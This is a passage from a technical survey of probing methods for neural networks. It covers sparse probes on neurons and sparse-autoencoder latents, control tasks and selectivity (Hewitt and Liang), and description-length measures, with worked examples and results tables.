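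For a single neuron, the difference of means does as well as optimal probing in less than a hundredth of the time. At k = 8, L1 regularisation and optimal probing do better, though by at most 0.016. Only these two methods account for what the other chosen neurons already provide, so redundancy among the individually top-ranked neurons probably explains the difference. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the difference of means when speed matters, and suggest using it to find promising neurons and layers before refining the results with optimal probing.

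The comparison may understate what the slower methods can do. To save time, the researchers first reduced every layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference of means, and to only 50 for optimal probing. This step would have removed a neuron like neuron 3 in the example before any method could select it. Optimal probing also had a 60-second limit, which it often reached at larger k, so many of the sets it found were not proven optimal.

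The random neurons score surprisingly high. A probe that always predicts "yes" has an F1 of 0.20 if 11% of examples are positive and 0.33 if 20% are, and most of the datasets are in or near that range. A probe on one random neuron reached an F1 of 0.573, and a probe on eight reached 85% of the score obtained with the eight neurons with the largest difference of means. The filter may explain part of this, since the random neurons presumably came from the same 1,024. Even so, a high score at k = 1 shows only that one neuron is enough to read the concept, and other neurons may also carry information about it.

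### Reading the score against k

A curve of scores for increasing k, the number of neurons the probe can use, is more informative than a single score. If the curve starts high and stays flat, one neuron provides nearly all the information a linear probe can extract. A jump at k = 2 or 3 suggests that a small group of neurons work together. A slow climb over hundreds of neurons, as in the search for a falsehood neuron, indicates that the concept is distributed.

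One can summarise the curve by the smallest k that achieves a set share of the full layer's improvement over the null score, which is the score a probe would get if the concept had no relation to the activations. Suppose a probe on the full layer identifies French with 99% accuracy, and a probe that always answers "not French" gets 89%. The improvement is 10 points, so a 90% share gives a target of 89 + 0.9 × 10 = 98%. Taking 90% of the full layer's accuracy instead would give a target of 89.1%, barely above the null score.

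The selection method also affects this number. In the table, the difference of means needs two neurons to reach 95% of its own score at k = 8, while L1 regularisation needs three. This makes concepts look more concentrated with the difference of means, but only because its score at k = 8 is lower. To reach the same score of 0.88, the difference of means needs five neurons and L1 regularisation needs only four.

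The smallest sufficient k can be well below the number of neurons that represent the concept. If two neurons both detect French perfectly, the curve is flat from k = 1, just as it would be with one. Finding the second neuron requires removing the first and probing again. In the early layers of Pythia 1B, Gurnee and colleagues usually found one to five neurons that stood out for each compound word, such as "social security", but all of the top 50 had a high F1. Additional neurons can also widen the margin between positive and negative examples after the classification is already almost perfect, which shows up in the probe's loss but not in F1. For compound words, the loss fell steadily as k grew and then abruptly levelled off. The researchers think this point might indicate how many neurons the model uses.

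A small k can change which concept the probe detects. Konz and colleagues probed an image classifier for the concept of snakes and traced which of the classifier's training images contributed most to the probes' predictions. For sparse probes, almost all of these images had a honeycomb-like texture resembling snake scales, and they differed from the images for the full probe. The sparse probes may therefore have detected scales rather than snakes. The accuracy curve for the study's other concept, a transition from fine detail to a smooth area, is coarse because there were only 20 validation images, so each one changed the accuracy by five percentage points.

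### Superposition, unions and intersections

If a 1-sparse probe performs poorly and a 3-sparse probe performs well, the concept may be in superposition, but Gurnee and colleagues point out two other explanations. The concept may be a union of finer concepts, as when separate neurons for soccer, baseball and basketball players together cover "athlete". It may also be an intersection of broader concepts, like "living female soccer player".

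| Explanation | Active neurons on a positive example | Each neuron alone | What else activates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | usually one | high precision, low recall | little |
| Intersection | all three | low precision, high recall | other cases of one broader concept, such as other women |
| Superposition | all three | low precision, high recall | unrelated inputs |

Checking whether neurons activate together shows whether a concept is a union of narrower ones. Suppose three neurons each respond to one kind of athlete, and the three kinds are equally common. Each neuron then responds to a third of the positive examples, and hardly any example activates two neurons. A probe on one of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. The three neurons for "social security", by contrast, all respond to the same phrase, so they activate together.

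All three neurons respond to every positive example in both an intersection and superposition, so co-activation cannot distinguish the two. The false positives are more informative, because a neuron for women responds to other women, while a neuron in superposition responds to unrelated phrases.

Looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can be misleading. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". But when the researchers ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Average activations for each word in the vocabulary are somewhat more reliable. These averages showed that the athlete neurons responded to words about their sport in general, and that the supposed ice hockey neuron was apparently a neuron for Canada.

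### The choice of negative examples

A probe finds neurons that separate the positive examples from whatever negative examples the researcher supplies. Suppose the concept is "politician". If the negative examples are all people with other occupations, a neuron for politics in general will do as well as a neuron for politicians. If they are random words, a neuron for people will do nearly as well, because few random words name a person. A better dataset would include both other people and political text that names no politician.

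The negative examples can also change how localised a concept seems. For each compound word, Gurnee and colleagues collected 2,000 excerpts that ended with it. As negatives, they used 4,000 excerpts in which another word followed the first half and 4,000 in which another word preceded the second half. Many individual neurons separated the compound words from these negatives almost perfectly, which suggests that each concept is localised in one neuron. But distinguishing "social security" from a broad range of text took three neurons.

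Rare negatives are easy to miss even in a random sample. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 when most of the negatives were random words from the papers. But in the raw counts, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest were section headings. Headings hardly affected the score because they are such a small share of all words.

Precision and recall can reveal mismatches of this kind. In Pythia 6.9B, a neuron found by probing for passive verbs had high recall and low precision, because it also responded to neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another neuron, found by probing for verbs, had high precision and low recall. It responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones. Averaging activations over a passage hides such details, so a neuron that responds only to French nouns would look like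 a neuron for French.

### Latents of sparse autoencoders

The same method works for units other than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors x of a layer, often the residual stream. It converts x into a longer vector z, most of whose elements are zero, and reconstructs x from it:

z = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The elements of z are called latents. Training minimises the difference between x and x̂ while keeping few latents active. If a layer stores many features in superposition, researchers hope that each feature gets its own latent. A concept spread over several neurons could then be read from one latent, so researchers use sparse probing to test how good an autoencoder is.

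*SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, includes such a test. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes it as covering 36 tasks, such as identifying professions or programming languages. The test averages each latent's activation over the text, selects the k latents whose means differ most between classes and fits a logistic regression. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead selects latents by the mutual information between their firing and the label. It tunes its probes with five-fold cross-validation on the training data and repeats the selection for each fold, because using the validation examples to choose latents would let chance matches inflate the validation score.

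In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled a larger and more varied collection of 113 yes-or-no tasks, now known as SAE-Probes. The tasks range from judging whether a headline appeared on the front page to judging whether one sentence implies another. They took the latents at the last token, chose k of them by the difference of means and fitted an L1-regularised logistic regression. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

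In Gemma 2 9B, probes on 16 or 128 autoencoder latents rarely beat probes on the full activation vector. When Kantamneni and colleagues used validation scores to choose between the two, they chose the latent probes on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test AUC fell slightly. Part of this gap comes from the autoencoders rather than from vague concepts or noisy labels. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes on the full activations reached an average F1 of 0.974 for these features, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88.

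A fairer test of localisation compares a few latents with a few neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that every new method of this kind should include that comparison. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) makes this comparison for transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The paper counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. It reports the average AUC on the 113 tasks, shown here for four of the models.

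| Model | Neurons, k = 1 | Latents, k = 1 | Neurons, k = 16 | Latents, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 |

Neurons did better than transcoder latents in all nine combinations of model and transcoder. For Llama 3.1 8B at k = 1, neurons scored higher on 79 tasks, lower on 15 and the same on 19. A transcoder with four times as many latents scored slightly lower, 0.839, so having more latents to choose from did not help. These results contradict the assumption that neurons are necessarily a poor basis for localising concepts, although autoencoders trained on the residual stream might compare differently.

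A single latent can fail because of absorption, in which other latents fire in place of the main one. For example, a latent for words that begin with L might stay inactive on "lion" because a latent for lions fires instead. The concept is then spread across several latents, and a probe needs several to cover it. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a test for absorption that first uses sparse probing to find the main latent for a letter.

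Latents are also as sensitive to the dataset as neurons. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase. Another latent distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it mainly responded to punctuation. In that dataset, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space.

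Differences between autoencoders are often too small for these tests to detect. In *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), six of seven training methods scored between 0.70 and 0.73 on the 113 tasks at k = 1 in Pythia 160M. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated the tests on one autoencoder with different random seeds. At k = 1, a single run of each of two autoencoders is conclusive only if their accuracies differ by at least 0.035 on the standard *SAEBench* test, or 0.004 on SAE-Probes. Results also depend on k. Among similar autoencoders, the standard test's rankings at k = 1 and k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4. On artificial data with known features, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 at k = 16, although some had recovered the features much better than others.

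Chanin also tested an encoder with random weights, adjusted so that about as many latents were active as in the trained autoencoder. On SAE-Probes, probes restricted to five latents scored 0.745 with the random encoder and 0.881 with the trained autoencoder.

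## Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score highly by memorising its training labels, without reading the concept from the network. If its training data label "river" as a noun, it can learn to output "noun" for any activation vector similar to the one for "river". To measure how much a probe can memorise in this way, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training it on a second task that can be solved only by memorising.

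### One random label per word

A control task keeps the inputs and the set of labels of a real task but makes the labels meaningless. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang built it as follows:

1. List the distinct words in the corpus, called word types.
2. For each word type, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that each tag is about as common as in the real data.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
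4. Train the same kind of probe on these labels with the same activation vectors, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

The labels follow no pattern across words, so knowing the labels of "river" and "lake" does not help predict the label of "stream". The network cannot have learned the labels, because the researchers invented them after training it. To do well on held-out sentences, the probe must identify each word from its vector and recall that word's label. It can only guess the labels of words that were absent from its training sentences, so its highest possible accuracy is the share of held-out words that also occur in those sentences, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

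Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Some tasks need a control based on random rules instead of random labels. In dependency prediction, the answer for each word is the position of the word it depends on grammatically. For example, a subject depends on its verb. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word.

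Suppose a corpus has only five words, and the real task is to distinguish nouns from verbs. The test set contains each word twice.

| Word | Real labels | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| dog | noun, noun | verb |
| river | noun, noun | noun |
| sing | verb, verb | noun |
| eat | verb, verb | verb |
| walk | noun, verb | noun |

One probe uses a single direction in the activations that separates nouns from verbs perfectly, so its accuracy on the real task is 100%. On the control task, it can only give one label to all five nouns and one to all five verbs. Its accuracy is highest when it labels both groups "noun", which is correct for 6 of the 10 words. Its selectivity is therefore 100 − 60 = 40 points.

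A second probe identifies each word and outputs the label that word had most often in training. It gets 100% on the control task but 90% on the real task, because it gives both occurrences of "walk" the same label. Its selectivity is therefore −10 points, although 90% accuracy would look respectable by itself. If the test set also contained two occurrences of a new word, the probe would get one of them right on average, and its control accuracy would fall to 11 out of 12, or 92%.

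### Part-of-speech probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang applied the method to ELMo, a language model from 2018. Its layer 0 computes a vector for each word from the word's spelling alone, and two further layers adjust that vector based on the rest of the sentence. They used nearly 40,000 sentences to train probes on layer 1, which has 1,024 dimensions.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
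|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All five probes do about equally well on the real task. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task, so the small improvement on the real task may come from the probe's greater capacity. Shrinking that layer to 10 units removes much of the memorising with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. The linear probe also memorises a great deal, so using one does not rule out memorising.

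Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it did not improve selectivity. Researchers normally use it to close the gap between training and test accuracy. A probe that memorises words has no such gap, because the same words appear in the test set with the same labels. Training on fewer sentences did improve selectivity, which suggests that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the control task.

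The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe detected signs of a plural and a proper noun separately and combined them itself.

The most selective probe is not always the best choice. In dependency prediction, the simplest probe had an accuracy of 89.0% and a selectivity of 6.6, while a probe with a hidden layer had an accuracy of 92.3% and a selectivity of −0.7. Part of that extra accuracy may reflect syntactic information that the simpler probe cannot extract.

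### A more accurate layer with lower selectivity

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's layer 1 was better than layer 2 for predicting parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang also found that layer 1 had higher accuracy, but layer 2 had higher selectivity. With a linear probe, layer 1 had an accuracy of 97.2% and a selectivity of 26.0, and layer 2 had 96.6% and 31.4. Probes with a hidden layer showed the same pattern.

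They attribute this to layer 1 being closer to the original word vectors, which makes the word itself easier to identify. Most words are each usually used as one part of speech, so a probe can use the word's identity as a shortcut. This shortcut is less available on layer 2, so the probe's nearly equal accuracy there suggests that it relies more on information about parts of speech. The same reasoning explains why an untrained version of ELMo nearly matched layer 2 in accuracy but had much lower selectivity.

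This explanation is still a hypothesis, because a lower control score shows only that the shortcut is harder to use, not what the probe used on the real task.

### Labels per word and labels per example

Researchers often use "control task" for a different procedure, in which they shuffle the labels among the examples. The two procedures measure different things, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs, which fits both.

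When each word type has a fixed label, what the probe memorises in training helps it in testing. Memorising does not help when each example has its own random label, because the test labels are unrelated to the training data. A probe with enough capacity can fit every shuffled training label, but its test accuracy will still be at chance.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports results for probes that distinguish three kinds of evidence for an answer in thirteen language models. With the real labels, accuracy was 0.69 for a model with 90 million parameters and 0.90 for one with 32 billion. With shuffled labels, it was 0.328 for both and between 0.326 and 0.341 for all thirteen. Subtracting the shuffled-label accuracy therefore takes about 0.33 off every result, which cannot correct for differences in capacity.

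Shuffled labels are still a useful check on the procedure. If test labels influenced the choice of neurons or of the probe's settings, a probe could score above chance even on shuffled labels. A control can also reveal that the answers are easy to guess. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether a two-layer probe could recover a model's answers from its activations. In six cases the probe seemed to recover the colour of an object, with the right answer among its ten best guesses more than 82% of the time. The control task showed that all six were false positives in which the probe was relying on how common each colour was.

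A control task with fixed labels doesn't work if none of the test words appear in the probe's training set. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed twelve concepts through the training of Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B. Five were statistics, such as how predictable a word is from the previous one. For these five, they put different words or word sequences in the probe's training and test sets, and gave each sequence a fixed random value in the control task. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the mean and negative for anything worse. The control scores were negative, so subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real score. When the data is split this way, a probe can't score well by memorising, and the real score is easier to interpret than selectivity.

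### Controls for position and sequence

Word identity is only one shortcut a probe could use instead of the concept. A suitable control depends on which shortcuts are available, and recent studies have adapted the method accordingly.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had Llama 3.1 8B write out its reasoning on questions from 25 tasks and saved the activation vector at each token. They then copied each vector into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the vector by whether the answer was correct. A linear probe predicted this label with an average AUC of 0.836. However, vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so the probe might only have worked out each vector's position. The researchers used two controls:

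- The first gives all vectors at the same position one fixed random label. It shows how well the probe can memorise arbitrary labels by position, and the average AUC was 0.615.
- The second shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate, so the score shows how much those rates alone can explain. The average AUC was 0.552.

The second control addresses the alternative explanation more directly, and the selectivity of 0.284 suggests that position accounts for little of the probe's performance. Only this control makes sense when a probe trained on one task is tested on another, because random position labels in one task have no relation to those in the next. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe for one task, judging causes, failed or nearly failed both checks, with an AUC of 0.524 and selectivities of −0.021 and 0.042.

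*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) studies small models that label every position in a sequence, for example with how deeply the brackets are nested there. Its control task gives each input the complete label sequence of another input. This preserves how common each label is at each position and how one label follows another, but breaks the link with the input. On the bracket task, control accuracy stayed between 0.2415 and 0.2432, close to the 0.2423 achieved by guessing from position alone. Probes trained on the real labels reached 1.0 in some layers of every model, so position alone cannot explain their accuracy. The control cannot measure memorising, however, because a probe cannot recall a test sequence's labels from training.

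Some researchers see no need for a control on word types. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, argues that a probe could not do the task from word identity alone, and that a single linear layer, which it uses as its probe, has little capacity to memorise. The second argument is weaker, because a linear probe on ELMo reached 71.2% accuracy on random labels.

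### Control accuracy depends on the network too

If the probe alone solves a control task, changing the network should not change the control score. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this with GPT-2 and a copy with randomly reset weights. They compared a linear probe, a probe with a hidden layer and a "prompting" probe, which places trained vectors before the text and makes the network itself output the part of speech.

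| Probe | Real task, GPT-2 (%) | Control task, GPT-2 (%) | Real task, random weights (%) | Control task, random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| With hidden layer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell for every probe when the weights were random, from 74.5% to 7.7% for the prompting probe. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily the probe can identify words in a given network. The two ways of judging probes also give conflicting results. The prompting probe ranks last by selectivity on GPT-2, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But with random weights, it barely beats always choosing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns the least about parts of speech by itself.

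Hewitt and Liang had already written that a probe must identify the word from its vector, and their explanation of the two ELMo layers relies on this being easier in one layer than in the other. The objection therefore applies mainly to treating control accuracy as a property of the probe alone. It matters most when comparing networks, because a network that encodes words more clearly will have lower selectivity even if it encodes the concept equally well.

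Selectivity can be negative for a concept that the network represents. Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity throughout training for two properties of a word's place in the sentence's grammatical structure, including its distance from the word it depends on. These properties vary with the sentence, while the control labels depend only on the word's identity, which is easy to read from the residual stream. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training, so its changes were informative even though it stayed negative.

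Pimentel and colleagues proposed keeping the labels and changing the activations instead. Their control function c might replace each BERT vector with the word's fastText vector, which ignores the sentence. The quantity of interest is then the gain in information:

gain = I(Y; A) − I(Y; c(A))

The true gain cannot be negative, because of the data-processing inequality, but an estimate of it can be, as with the −0.13 bits for BERT and fastText in Turkish.

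Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two approaches are almost equivalent if both use the probe's loss instead of its accuracy. They start by splitting the average loss into three parts:

loss = H(Y) − I(Y; A) + D

Here D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. A low loss can therefore come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well, as Hewitt and Liang argued. Subtracting the real loss from the control loss leaves I(Y; A) plus an error that depends on the difference between the two values of D.

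This derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. This holds for labels shuffled per example, but not for labels fixed per word type, because the activations encode the word, which determines the label. The experimental support is also modest. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz regard this as high agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of a single criterion correlated about as weakly.

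### Error reduction near the ceiling

A difference in accuracy can also hide how much better one score is than another. Suppose one probe gets 97% on the real task and 90% on the control task, and another gets 70% and 63%. Both have a selectivity of 7 points. But the first makes 3 errors per hundred instead of 10, while the second makes 30 instead of 37. The error-reduction ratio captures this difference:

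error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

Selectivity is 0.70 for the first probe and 0.19 for the second. Considering selectivity changes the comparison between layers for Hewitt and Liang's ELMo probes.

| Probe | Layer | Selectivity | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 26.0 | 0.90 |
| Linear | 2 | 31.4 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 4.5 | 0.63 |
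| One hidden layer | 2 | 8.8 | 0.75 |

Layer 2's advantage disappears with the linear probe and remains with the other one, so the reversal depends partly on the choice of scale.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) used this ratio for predicted city locations, where the error is a distance in kilometres and a plain difference would be hard to interpret. With a hidden-layer probe, the ratio was 0.48 for the smaller version of BERT and 0.59 for the larger one. The control shuffled the locations among the cities, so these figures show an improvement over uninformed guessing but do not correct for memorising. The ratio is also unstable when the control error is very small. Errors of 2% on the real task and 1% on the control task give a ratio of −1, although the accuracies differ by only one percentage point.

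### Description length

A probe's accuracy after training does not show how hard the task was to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) therefore measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Labels that are easy to predict from the activations can be sent in fewer bits.

Their online code sends the labels in blocks:

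1. Send the first block without any prediction, at log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible labels.
2. Train a probe on all the labels sent so far. The receiver can train an identical probe, so nobody needs to send its weights.
3. Use the probe to encode the next block. Each label costs as many bits as the probe's loss on it.
4. Repeat until the receiver has all the labels, and add up the bits.

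Suppose there are 1,000 labels of two kinds, split into blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 1 bit per label on both tasks. On the real task, the second block takes 0.3 bits per label and the third takes 0.2, for a total of 100 + 120 + 100 = 320 bits. On the control task, the probe has not been trained on most of the words in the second block, so that block takes 0.9 bits per label, and the third takes 0.5. The total is 100 + 360 + 250 = 710 bits, even if both probes are equally accurate after training on all the labels.

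A second method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It treats each weight as a range of plausible values and uses fewer bits for weights that need little precision. Training minimises the total bits needed to describe the weights and the labels, and removes units that add more bits than they save.

Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The code lengths below are for the online code, in thousands of bits.

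| Layer | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Code length, real | Code length, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe predicted the random labels more accurately than the real ones, but the random labels took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Across ten probe designs at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, while the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten. The variational code gave similar results. At layer 1, it cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real task, but left 272 and 260 for the control task.

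The real labels have a shorter code at layer 1 than at layer 2, a ranking that matches accuracy but not selectivity. Code length also ranked the layers more reliably than accuracy did. Accuracy was higher at layer 1 with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) but higher at layer 2 with another (97.48% against 97.38%), while the code lengths of the two layers stayed well apart across five seeds.

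Code length also distinguished a trained ELMo from one with random weights above layer 0. For parts of speech at layer 1, accuracy was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, while their online codes were 192,000 and 294,000 bits long, respectively. But when the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at layer 2 was slightly longer for the trained model (56,800 bits) than for the random one (54,300), the opposite of the expected result.

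Code length depends on the number of examples and on how the researcher trains the probe, so both must be the same when comparing probes. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that the online code has no explicit penalty for model complexity. A probe on 16,384 neurons therefore gets a longer code than one on 2,048 only if it predicts the labels worse at some point in training.

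## Selectivity measured on small sets of neurons

In Hewitt and Liang's control task experiments, the probe read every dimension of a layer. A k-sparse probe reads only k neurons, which leaves it less room to memorise, but a search has picked those neurons for how well they fit the labels. Its selectivity can be defined as its accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy of another k-sparse probe on the control task. This definition does not specify which neurons the control probe reads.

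### Reusing the neurons or repeating the search

Let R(S) be the held-out accuracy of a probe trained on the real labels with a set S of k neurons, and C(S) the same for the control labels. Let S_real be the set that a selection method picks for the real labels, and S_control the set it picks for the control labels. There are then two kinds of selectivity:

reused-set selectivity = R(S_real) − C(S_real)

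repeated-search selectivity = R(S_real) − C(S_control)

Reused-set selectivity shows how much of the score a probe on these neurons could get by memorising words. Repeated-search selectivity shows how much better the whole procedure, including the search, does on the real labels than on meaningless control labels. It is usually lower than reused-set selectivity, because a probe predicts the control labels better from S_control, the neurons chosen for them, than from S_real. When k equals d, the probe uses every neuron, so both measures equal ordinary selectivity.

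An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose four nouns (dog, river, lake, lamp) and four verbs (sing, eat, bring, forget) all occur equally often. Coin tosses give the control label "heads" to dog, lake, sing and bring, and "tails" to the rest. Each neuron either fires for a word or does not, and a 1-sparse probe gives one label to the words that activate its neuron and one label to the others.

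| Neuron | Fires for | Correct on real task | Correct on control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog, river, lake, lamp | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 2 | dog, river | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 3 | dog, lake, sing | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

In a layer with only neurons 1 and 2, both kinds of selectivity are 100 − 50 = 50 points. Adding neuron 3 to the layer leaves reused-set selectivity at 50 points, because the control probe must still use neuron 1. Repeated-search selectivity falls to 100 − 87.5 = 12.5 points, because the search for the control task finds neuron 3. Neuron 1 detects nouns equally well in both layers, but finding a neuron with a perfect score by search is less impressive in the larger layer.

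A repeated search has to include every step that looked at the labels:

1. Draw a random label for each word type.
2. Redo any preliminary filtering, the ranking of the neurons and the choice of regularisation strength, using the random labels.
3. Train a probe on the k neurons this produces and score it on held-out data.
4. Repeat with other random labels and average the scores.

The filtering step is easy to overlook. If a control probe for Pythia 6.9B chose from the 1,024 neurons that Gurnee and colleagues kept after filtering with the real labels, it would have only a sixteenth of the candidates that the real search started with. For each combination of concept and layer, repeating the search for twenty random labellings would take 6 seconds with the difference of means and nearly 18 minutes with optimal sparse probing, at the runtimes they measured.

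Both kinds of selectivity depend on k, the number of neurons the probe uses. With no neurons, both probes can only predict the most common label, so selectivity is close to zero. It rises as the first neurons improve accuracy on the real task. Once that accuracy levels off, further neurons mainly help the control probe, and selectivity falls. Two selectivity figures are therefore comparable only if they were measured at the same k.

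### Counting the dimensions a task needs

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked the dimensions (which they call neurons) of translation and language models by the weights of a linear probe. They trained the probe on all dimensions with a penalty on both the absolute and the squared weights. For each label, such as "noun", they took the dimensions with the largest absolute weights until these made up a small percentage of the label's total weight. They then raised the percentage in steps, adding new dimensions to the end of the ranking.

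One test of the ranking kept only the top or bottom 10% of a translation model's dimensions and measured the probe's accuracy on English parts of speech. Setting the other dimensions to zero without retraining the probe gave an accuracy of 69.8% for the top 10% and 15.8% for the bottom 10%. Retraining the probe on the dimensions that were kept raised these figures to 89.1% and 80.6%. Most of the apparent difference between good and bad dimensions therefore came from using weights that the probe had learned for the full set.

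The study has a baseline that only memorises, but no control task. The baseline gives each word its most frequent tag in training, and gives unknown words the most common tag overall. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the translation models, with retrained probes.

| Task | Memorised tags | All dimensions | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, English | 91.6 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
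| Parts of speech, French | 92.8 | 93.2 | 88.4 | 91.1 |
| Parts of speech, German | 89.3 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 92.8 |
| Semantic tags, English | 84.2 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 87.8 |

For German parts of speech and English semantic tags, a probe using a tenth of the dimensions is more accurate than memorisation, so it must be reading something beyond the identity of familiar words. For English and French parts of speech, a probe using a fifth of the dimensions is no more accurate than memorisation. Those probes may be reading parts of speech from the network, but recognising words could also explain their accuracy.

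Dalvi and colleagues also counted the dimensions that make up the top quarter of each label's weight. There were several dozen for nouns, verbs and adjectives, fewer than ten for question adverbs such as "where", and a couple for months of the year. They conclude that open categories are more distributed than closed ones, but the difference may instead arise because closed categories contain few words. Two dimensions might be enough to pick out twelve month names even if the network doesn't treat months as a category. A control task with an equally small group of random words would help distinguish these explanations.

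Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, added control tasks to this method. They joined all the layers of a model into one long vector, ranked its dimensions and retrained a probe on the top 1%, 2% and so on. They stopped when accuracy came within about half a point of a probe on all dimensions. They then trained control probes both on all dimensions and on the selected ones, so their selectivity for small sets is of the reused-set kind. These are their results for parts of speech:

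| Model | Dimensions | Selected | Accuracy, all (%) | Accuracy, selected (%) | Selectivity, all | Selectivity, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9,984 | 400 | 96.0 | 95.9 | 14.5 | 31.7 |
| XLNet | 9,984 | 400 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 23.5 | 31.8 |
| Transformer ELMo | 7,168 | 430 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 22.7 | 37.3 |
| ELMo | 3,072 | 368 | 96.5 | 96.2 | 19.8 | 38.5 |

The selected dimensions match the accuracy of the full vector with much higher selectivity. Durrani and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the probe memorises less and that the selection is good. The figures support the first interpretation, since control accuracy in BERT (accuracy minus selectivity) fell from 81.6% to 64.2%. The figures support the second less strongly, because a probe can memorise less with any 400 dimensions than with 9,984. Crediting the selection would require the accuracy and selectivity of a probe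 retrained on 400 random dimensions.

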